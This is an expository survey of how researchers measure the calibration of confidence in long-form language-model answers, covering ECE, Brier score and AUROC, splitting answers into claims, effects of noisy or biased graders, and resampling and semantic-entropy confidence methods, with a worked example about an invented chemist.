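# Calibration of long-form and open-ended answers from language models

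## What calibration means when the answer is a paragraph

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Some of its answers to questions are false, and these usually read as smoothly as the true ones. One remedy is to give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right, so 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct.

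Weather forecasters met the problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a way to score forecasts of rain that would not tempt a forecaster to write down anything other than what he believed. Machine learning later took up the question for classifiers, programs that choose one label from a fixed list. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that much later work uses, which is that for every value $p$ between 0 and 1

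$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) found that image classifiers of the time were more accurate than those of the 1990s but worse calibrated, with average confidence well above accuracy.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This definition works for labels because each one is either right or wrong. But a paragraph about a chemist's life may get her birthplace right and her prize wrong, and then it is unclear what should be correct 70% of the time.

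### A reliability table and three scores

Suppose a model has made 100 separate claims, each with a confidence, and somebody has checked them all.

| Confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

This invented model is overconfident in every row. A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that are true on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many claims each point represents, as Guo and colleagues warn, so the column of counts is worth keeping.

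**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its number of claims:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in row $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of them that are true and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. The table gives 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.09. Real confidences take many values, so researchers first sort the claims into bins, commonly ten of equal width. Many papers multiply the result by 100 and report it in points. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports between 2.97 and 9.83 points on most of its datasets for the narrow task of judging whether a text is favourable to a named person or thing. *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports 34.1 points for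 GPT-5.2-high, which the paper describes as reasonable, and 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models in that test were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

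The table's Brier score is 0.189, and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice as large.) Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A false claim has a squared error of 0.81 at confidence 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.6. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

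**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a true claim picked at random has higher confidence than a false claim picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a bet on such a pair wins. The table gives 0.77. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could halve every confidence it reports and keep the same AUROC.

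### Why calibration and ranking must be read together

If the same model instead assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all 100 claims, 60 of which are true, confidence matches accuracy in the single bin and the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0. But the confidence values no longer help a user tell which 40 claims are false. The other two metrics reflect this loss, with the Brier score rising to 0.24 and AUROC dropping to 0.5.

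*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition, because calibration is a property of a whole population of cases and does not require telling one case from another. Brier made the same point in 1950. In his worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster with no skill would do best to forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time. That scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts. He added that close agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not establish that the forecasts are useful, and that the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 and 1.

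*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same problem with 100,000 questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each. An estimator that always gave the overall average scored 0.00 on ECE, 0.25 on Brier and 0.50 on AUROC. A second estimator used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answers. It scored 0.01, 0.17 and 0.83, which would look respectable in a results table, although it gave the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. The second estimator is more worrying for long answers, because all the claims in a paragraph respond to one question and would therefore get the same confidence.

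Real methods can also reach low ECE without ranking answers well. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to give its confidence. Both reached similarly low ECE in most cases, but with few labelled examples one of them ranked answers worse. The paper attributes this to that model's confidence having learned only broad trends, such as the average accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), by contrast, several open models separated right from wrong answers well while their ECE stayed high. This second problem is easier to fix. Recalibration, a correction fitted on held-out data, can map well-ordered scores to better probabilities, but no rescaling can produce a ranking from a constant score. However, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv found that recalibrating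 by bins gave the lowest ECE of the methods they tried but harmed the ranking, presumably because every item in a bin ends up with the same number.

The Brier score responds to both properties, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With bins as before and $\bar{y}$ for the overall share true,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

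The identity is exact when all claims in a bin share one confidence. The middle term, resolution, measures how far the bins differ from one another in accuracy. In the table the three terms are 0.008, 0.059 and 0.240. For the constant 0.6 the first two are zero and the third is still 0.240. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that signals with similar ECEs can differ substantially in resolution. Its three confidence signals had ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, differences too small to distinguish from chance, yet the signal based on behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of the verbal one. The signals were pooled over different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

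### Five claims about a chemist

A model asked for a short biography of an invented person might write, "Marta Kolvig, born in Bergen, studied at the University of Oslo and took her doctorate in 1958. She worked in electrochemistry and won the Halvorsen Medal." This biography contains five claims. In this example, each claim has a confidence, and a checker has determined which claims are true.

| Claim | Content | Confidence | True? |
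|---|---|---|---|
| A | birthplace | 0.9 | yes |
| B | university | 0.8 | yes |
| C | year of doctorate | 0.6 | no |
| D | field | 0.9 | yes |
| E | prize | 0.4 | no |

The mean confidence is 0.72 and the share of claims that are true is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.12 on average. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.16, which average to a Brier score of 0.116. Every true claim has higher confidence than every false one, so AUROC is 1, and a reader who checked only the two least confident claims would have caught both errors.

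ECE is not very reliable on so few claims. It is 0.28 with ten bins and 0.12 with two bins split at 0.5. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* reports an ECE of 36.51 points and an AUROC of 0.528 on one slice of 15 items, but draws no conclusion from that slice. Five claims are enough to illustrate the calculation, but judging a model's calibration takes hundreds or thousands of claims from many answers.

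### What a paragraph leaves undefined

The scores need only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each item. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that most current benchmarks already supply both, and that developers neglect calibration out of habit. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They concede that open-ended text poses a real difficulty, because neither the confidence nor the verdict has a settled definition there. In the biography above, someone had to decide what to score, what to count as correct and where to get the confidence.

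One could score the whole biography, each sentence, each claim or each token. Amit and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model multiplying two matrices. If one entry should be 135 and the model writes -130, scoring each character gives partial credit for a wrong number, while scoring the whole matrix ignores the correct entries. They score each entry. Prose doesn't divide into entries like a matrix, and most work on long answers scores each claim, a single statement that can be checked on its own. *LitCab* (2023), for instance, uses a second model to extract the claims from the text, writing each as one sentence.

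A single confidence score for a whole answer is ambiguous, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. A score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that everything in the answer is right, or certainty that 70% of it is right. For the chemist, the expected share of true claims is 0.72, but the chance that all five are true, if the claims were independent, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.16.

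The unit also affects ranking. One can compare a model's confidence in true and false claims pooled from many answers, or only in those within the same answer. A model may do well on the pooled comparison merely by being more confident on easy questions. Amit and colleagues measured both. Within single answers, at the finest unit they used, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Their tasks, such as producing matrices and code outputs, have exactly known right answers, so an unreliable grader cannot explain the result.

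A person or a program must grade each claim as correct or incorrect, and the rules for doing so differ. *LitCab* counts a claim as correct if a source supports it and as incorrect otherwise, so a prize that no source mentions gets the same mark as one that the records contradict. A claim can also be true but irrelevant, so *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) weights correctness by relevance to the question. Under that rule, a true remark about the climate of Bergen would add little to the biography's score. Graders also make mistakes. Random mistakes add noise to the scores, but Amit and colleagues describe a worse kind, errors that share a bias with the confidence scores and so distort AUROC systematically. A model that grades its own claims may well make such errors.

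Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three sources for a model's confidence: the probabilities it gave to its tokens, the confidence it states when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ. The token probabilities of a whole paragraph depend on the choice of words as much as on the facts, so *LitCab* uses only the tokens of the passage behind each claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests other methods, including asking the model for more answers and counting how many support the claim, and asking it directly whether the claim is true. On the same biographies from one small model, Llama 3 8B, counting gave an ECE of 10.0 points, while asking directly, with the surrounding text supplied, gave 35.5. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, put the confidence into the prose itself, in phrases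 such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", and judge it by whether people who read the text make calibrated predictions.

### The order of the measurement

A typical claim-by-claim measurement runs as follows, with the chemist as the case.

1. Split the answer into claims, here A to E.
2. Grade each claim 1 or 0, here 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. Attach a confidence to each claim, here 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4. Some papers do this before grading, which is harmless so long as neither step has access to the other's result.
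4. Combine the claims, if the user needs a judgement of the whole answer: a mean confidence of 0.72 against a share true of 0.60. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so an answer can look better calibrated than its claims.
5. Score the results over many answers, with ECE or Brier for the numbers and AUROC for the ranking.

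## Splitting an answer into claims and grading each one

Splitting and grading, steps 1 and 2 of that measurement, produce the labels that researchers score each confidence against. If a grader mistakenly marks a true claim false, the error counts against the model's calibration exactly as a false claim would, so the measured calibration depends on the labels as much as on the confidences.

### Extracting the claims

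Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and divided each biography into claims, which they call atomic facts. They chose so small a unit because sentences mix truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them contained both supported and unsupported facts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the split and human annotators revised it. A second group of annotators then marked each fact as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. The score of an answer $y$ is

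$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $A_y$ is the list of facts in the answer and $C$ is the knowledge source, here Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. Without them PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%.

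The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet them fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

Outside biographies, the extraction step can produce claims that have lost their subject or are irrelevant to the question. FActScore's extractor produced "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can look up without knowing who he is. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, added a model call that replaces vague references with names and another that drops irrelevant claims. It then checks what remains with Google Search. The same group built LongFact, a set of questions about concepts and objects in 38 topics, to test models beyond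 biographies. The extra calls are slow, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the relevance check also removes claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore, uses a single extraction call, in which the extractor gets the sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes claims with the names already filled in.

The other problem is text that nobody could check, such as advice, opinion, fiction and metaphor. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from this text too, and annotators found "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" among SAFE's claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the time and place details needed to identify it. From GPT-4's answers, it extracted 2.08 claims per sentence for biographies, 0.92 for ordinary chat and 0.03 for short stories, so stories provide almost no claims for measuring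 calibration.

Three raters compared the two methods' claim lists and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favours VeriScore because Song and colleagues, to save time, ran SAFE without its relevance check, which is meant to filter out irrelevant claims. They also told raters to prefer the list with the most verifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to extract.

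### How the splitter changes the score

SAFE also split answers too finely. It extracted from one sentence that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so one piece of information counts four times.

The chemist's biography from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose she did take a doctorate, but not in 1958, and never won a medal. A splitter that breaks answers into finer claims might add "she was born", "she studied", "she studied at a university", "she took a doctorate" and "she won a medal" to the original five claims.

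| Unit | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Five claims | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Ten overlapping claims | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |

The text is the same in every row. Most of the extra claims are safe ones that a model would give confidence near 1, so they fill the top bin with correct predictions and can lower ECE even though the model has not improved. They can also raise AUROC, since trivially true claims are easy to rank above false ones.

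If anything, VeriScore splits answers too coarsely. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. A splitter that separated each fact would mark only the date wrong. Papers that use different splitters therefore measure accuracy and ECE over different units. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences with claims as the unit, using many confidence methods. Claims generally gave better results.

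### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Once a claim can be understood on its own, a program looks for evidence. VeriScore uses the claim as a Google Search query and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. A model then decides whether the results support the claim.

Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims against search results by hand. All three graded the same 50 claims and agreed completely on 82% of them. The search results supported 55% of the 320 claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because no result confirmed some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Of the 144 claims in this sample with that label, 135 were inconclusive.

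That is defensible for measuring how well sourced a text is, but riskier for calibration. If a model gives 0.9 to an obscure true claim that Google's snippets happen not to mention, the claim enters the reliability table as a confident error. The same problem arises with Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had been labeled unsupported. Seven had been labeled that way largely because a page that should have mentioned them did not, including the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Annotators had mislabeled three more.

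Human grading cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic grader that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each fact is true or false. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%. With ChatGPT as the grader, the estimate was 47.6% when it had the passages and 82.1% when it didn't. The best variant for InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies used a small LLaMA model and came within 1.4 and 0.4 points of the human scores, respectively.

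Those small differences, however, are between totals. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than the LLaMA grader, but most of its mistakes passed unsupported facts as supported, while the LLaMA grader's mistakes roughly cancelled out. A calibration study pairs each label with the confidence of one claim, so a wrong label distorts the results even when another wrong label offsets it in the total. Such a study therefore needs the error rate on individual labels, rather than the error rate below 2% that the paper's abstract reports for the automatic grader. Min and colleagues themselves warn that their grader is imperfect on individual judgements.

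Later pipelines use stronger models for the same steps. Of the four models that Song and colleagues tried as verifiers, GPT-4o agreed best with their annotators. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses GPT-4o both to split the answers and to check the claims, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, was trained and tested on labels that VeriScore assigned, so agreement with those labels cannot reveal VeriScore's mistakes. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia retriever and compared the two versions. Their counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. These are again counts per answer, and the lower correlation is for the claims that a confidence score is supposed to catch.

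### What precision leaves out

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, but doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its score by writing less. GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography and the Alpaca models about 17, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate with the score.

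SAFE's remedy, which VeriScore adopted, is to combine precision with a rough measure of recall. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims have support, and a full answer should contain $K$ supported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

The chemist's biography has three good claims out of five. With $K = 10$, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.3 and its $F_1@10$ is 0.4. Models can rank differently by $F_1@K$ than by precision. In the SAFE results that *HalluLens* (2025) recounts, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its $F_1@64$ was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

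The score depends heavily on $K$. GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 when $K$ rose to 178. SAFE bases $K$ on the answer length that people prefer. VeriScore uses the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models being compared, and *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, so adding a model to the comparison can change another model's score. This recall also ignores which claims an answer includes. A biography of Mary I with enough minor facts would get full recall even if it left out how she became queen. Calibration, like precision, doesn't account for omissions, because a model attaches confidence only to what it wrote.

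### A grader that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.95 to 1,000 claims and 950 of them are true. It is perfectly calibrated. A grader that flips 10% of labels at random will pass 855 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, 860 in all. The model now appears to be right 86% of the time at 95% confidence, and its ECE is 9 points when it should be 0. If a share $a$ of the claims is true and the grader flips a fraction $e$ of the labels, the share it marks true is

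$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a).$$

| Confidence and true share | Share marked true, 10% flipped |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |

When a grader flips some labels at random, the reliability diagram flattens around the middle, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom. Recalibrating on labels with a 10% flip rate would make calibration worse, because the model would learn to report 0.86 for claims that are 95% likely to be true. *Atomic Calibration* calls an ECE of around 10 points a significant calibration gap. On claims that are mostly true, a 10% flip rate could produce nearly all of a gap that size, so readers need the grader's error rate to interpret it.

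Real graders do not flip both ways equally often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by two rates, its sensitivity $q_1$ (how often it passes a correct answer) and its specificity $q_0$ (how often it fails an incorrect one), and estimates both on a sample that humans have also labelled. If the grader marks a share $p$ correct, solving for the true share gives

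$$a = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

which turns 0.86 back into 0.95 when both rates are 0.9. The correction works for a whole reliability table only if the rates are the same in every confidence bin. That is doubtful, because obscure claims are probably harder for the grader as well as for the model.

Ranking suffers more than calibration does. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the effect when a grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence scores. Their result simplifies to

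$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(t + n - 1),$$

where $t$ is the share of claims marked true that really are true, and $n$ the share of claims marked false that really are false. Amit and colleagues, whose benchmark avoids graders altogether, calculate that a perfect ranking would measure 0.90 with 10% of labels flipped. They assume equal numbers of right and wrong items. In the example above, where 95% of claims are true, the grader marks 140 claims false and 95 of those are true, so $n$ is only 0.32 and a perfect ranking measures about 0.66. The better the model's facts, the less an ordinary grader can tell anyone about its ranking.

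Even so, random errors shrink every method's AUROC by the same factor. With enough data, the best confidence method still comes out on top.

### When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

That protection disappears if the grader's mistakes correlate with the confidence scores. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are true, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Suppose also that 20 of the 30 false claims are popular misconceptions that the grader, trained on much the same text, accepts. The grader then passes 90 claims, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. A grader that misjudged a random 10% of claims would pass about 66, which exaggerates the overconfidence but doesn't hide it. Grading more claims doesn't reduce the bias from correlated mistakes.

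Santilli and colleagues showed that answer length can distort tests of confidence methods. They tested eight methods on four question sets with four small open models, and changed only the grader, using seven in turn. Some graders measure word overlap with a reference answer. A common one, ROUGE-L (F1), gives longer answers lower marks because it penalizes extra words. One common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it also falls as answers get longer. The two biases reinforce each other under graders of this kind. A baseline that used only the answer's length did about as well as the confidence methods under these graders, but it came last when language models did the grading.

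Language-model graders agreed most closely with the human verdicts on 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Santilli and colleagues recommend these graders, provided that someone first checks them against people on the task at hand. They also warn against using one model as both the grader and the source of confidence, since its mistakes would then tend to inflate its own AUROC. Their answers were single sentences with known references, so the length result may not carry over to paragraphs. The algebra does carry over, and the warning about shared models also applies to pipelines in which one company's models write the text, split it into claims and check them.

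### Twenty labels checked by hand

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked some of a grader's labels in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list and gave a confidence for every claim. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, then graded the 100 claims against each person's Wikipedia article without access to the confidences. It marked 20 claims contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 by hand and changed 15 to supported or insufficient evidence, which left five contradicted claims out of 100.

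A decent grader could have a false-alarm rate close to the audit's 15 in 20. When false claims are rare, even a grader that is right 90% of the time will produce mostly false alarms, 95 out of 140 in the example above. If the 20 labels are independent, the audit is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

The five remaining contradictions are too few to show much. Supported claims had a mean confidence of 0.919 and contradicted ones 0.830, with an AUROC of 0.884, but moving a single false claim from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower that AUROC by 0.2. One of the five had a confidence of at least 0.9, so the true share of contradicted claims with confidence that high could be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. The claims also come in groups of five about the same person, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of claims. Meyer and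 colleagues call the result descriptive.

They also report hand-checking only the claims marked contradicted, which is a weakness because a false claim that the grader passed would have stayed in the supported group. This kind of check can lower the error count but never raise it, so it tends to make a model look better than it is. An audit meant to estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity has to sample both the claims the grader passed and the claims it failed, and it should include a larger share of the failed claims when there are few of them.

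### Grading against a reference or a rubric

Some questions come with a reference answer, a short text that the benchmark's makers consider correct, and the grader decides whether the model's answer means the same thing. Santilli and colleagues told their human annotators to ignore their own knowledge and to allow extra detail as long as it did not contradict the reference. That is sensible for a one-line question, but a paragraph can pass with the right name and three invented details, so the label covers only one of its claims.

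Reference answers are sometimes wrong or too narrow. In a separate test on 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues first graded by text matching, then inspected every apparent error but, again, none of the answers marked correct. Text matching had rejected "Dolenz, The Monkees" because the reference was "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)", and another reference gave Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. After they corrected the grades and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919. Models are usually confident about answers like these, so the bad references had made them look overconfident.

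Many requests, such as for advice on a rash or a lesson plan, call for neither a list of facts nor a single right answer. Graders then often use a rubric, a set of criteria written in advance, each worth a number of points. A rubric for the rash might give points for naming the symptoms that call for a doctor and for not recommending a prescription drug. Because a rubric can list what an answer should include, graders can use it to penalize omissions, which they cannot do with FActScore. A confidence of 0.6 in the whole answer has no obvious frequency to match, because a score of 6 points out of 10 is not an event that either happens or doesn't. Researchers can instead ask for the probability that the answer meets each criterion, or that its total exceeds a pass mark, and score those probabilities with ECE or Brier as usual. These probabilities apply only to one rubric as read by one grader,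 and graders are much more likely to disagree about a criterion such as "explains clearly" than about a date of birth.

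## Estimating confidence in a claim by sampling more answers

After an answer is split into claims and each claim is graded true or false, step 3 assigns a confidence to each claim. One way to do this is resampling, which means asking the model the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers support the claim. Resampling needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

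Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *LUQ* that this method assumes a model's answers to a question vary more when the model is less certain. Under this assumption, a model should repeat facts it has learned across answers, while details it makes up should differ. In their example, sampled answers about Ramesses IV often agree that he was the third pharaoh of Egypt's 20th Dynasty but disagree about the dates of his reign.

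The answers can vary only if the model picks its tokens with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the answers would be nearly identical and every claim would get a confidence near 1. Researchers therefore draw the extra samples at a higher temperature, often 1, and the resulting confidence depends partly on that choice.

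Suppose we sample ten biographies of Marta Kolvig, the invented chemist, and nine support claim A (her birthplace), eight support B (university), six support C (year of doctorate), nine support D (field) and four support E (prize). Dividing each count by ten gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the confidences used in the first section's example. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as support.

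### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The simplest scorer compares the claim $s$ with each of the $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and averages the results:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s).$$

The function $\eta$ usually comes from an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first implies the second ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$), or does neither. Researchers have turned these probabilities into a score in three ways, which differ only when a sample doesn't mention the claim.

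| The sample | $p_e$ | $1 - p_c$ | $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports the claim | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| contradicts the claim | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| doesn't mention it | near 0 | near 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Claim E, about the Halvorsen Medal, is false. Suppose four of the ten biographies mention the medal and the other six don't mention any prizes. Averaging $p_e$ gives claim E a score of about 0.4. Leaving out those six gives 4 out of 4, or 1.0. Averaging $1 - p_c$ also gives 1.0, because none of the biographies contradict the claim. The other four claims keep their scores if the samples that don't support them contradict them. Claim E then ranks above every true claim, the AUROC for this biography falls from 1 to 0.5, and the Brier score rises from 0.116 to 0.284.

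LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) uses the ratio in the last column. Zhang and colleagues leave out the neutral probability because, they argue, neutral sentences generally don't affect how factual an answer is. But when a sample doesn't mention the claim, $p_e$ and $p_c$ are both tiny, and small differences between them can change the ratio a lot. If $p_e$ is 0.02 and $p_c$ is 0.01, the sample contributes 0.67 and the medal claim scores about 0.8. If they are 0.01 and 0.04, it scores about 0.5. Bouchard and colleagues tried all three scores on claims and found that plain $p_e$ ranked them best in every setting. On biographies its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.79, against 0.63 to 0.73 for $1 - p_c$. This suggests that when a sample doesn't mention a claim, that is weak evidence against it, and a scorer should use it.

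The basic version of LUQ scores sentences, and a variant called LUQ-Atomic scores claims. Zhang and colleagues compared every answer with all the others and averaged the results to get one uncertainty value for each question. On biographies, the correlation between this uncertainty and the answer's FActScore ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers wanted a score that ranks answers and did not try to calibrate it.

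### Comparing a claim with its closest match

An entailment model may do poorly when one of its two texts is a whole biography. A matched scorer avoids this by splitting the sampled answers as well. It compares the claim with every claim in a sample, keeps the highest score, and averages over the samples:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\; \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s).$$

LUQ-Pair matches sentences in this way, and Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently beat basic LUQ. Bouchard and colleagues found no such advantage in ranking individual sentences. On biographies, comparing sentences with whole answers did better than sentence matching for all five models. On science and geography questions, the two methods' scores were mostly within 0.01 of each other.

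The choice of $\eta$ matters even more here. Nearly every sample contains some sentence that is unrelated to the medal and so doesn't contradict the claim. With $1 - p_c$ as the score, the maximum comes from such a sentence, and every claim scores close to 1 whether it is true or false. On the science and geography questions, this combination had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.50.

### Turning a claim into a question

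Both of those scorers depend on what the sampled biographies mention. A question-based scorer instead uses questions directly about each claim. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, which works as follows for long answers.

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Have a model write a question to which the claim is the answer, such as "Which prize did Marta Kolvig win?"
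3. Ask the question several times, without showing the original biography.
4. Group the replies that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups.

If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy of the replies is 0 when they all agree and grows as they scatter. Suppose a model is asked five times which prize a woman won, and it answers the Halvorsen Medal twice, another prize twice and no prize once. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.05. The largest possible entropy with five replies is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. Dividing 1.05 by 1.61 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.34.

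With question-based scorers, every sampled reply addresses the fact being checked, so there are no omissions to interpret. But these scorers have trouble with questions that have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is what her profession was, and a model can correctly reply comedian, writer, presenter, actress or singer. Those replies disagree, so the true claim gets a low score. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead would give the answer away.

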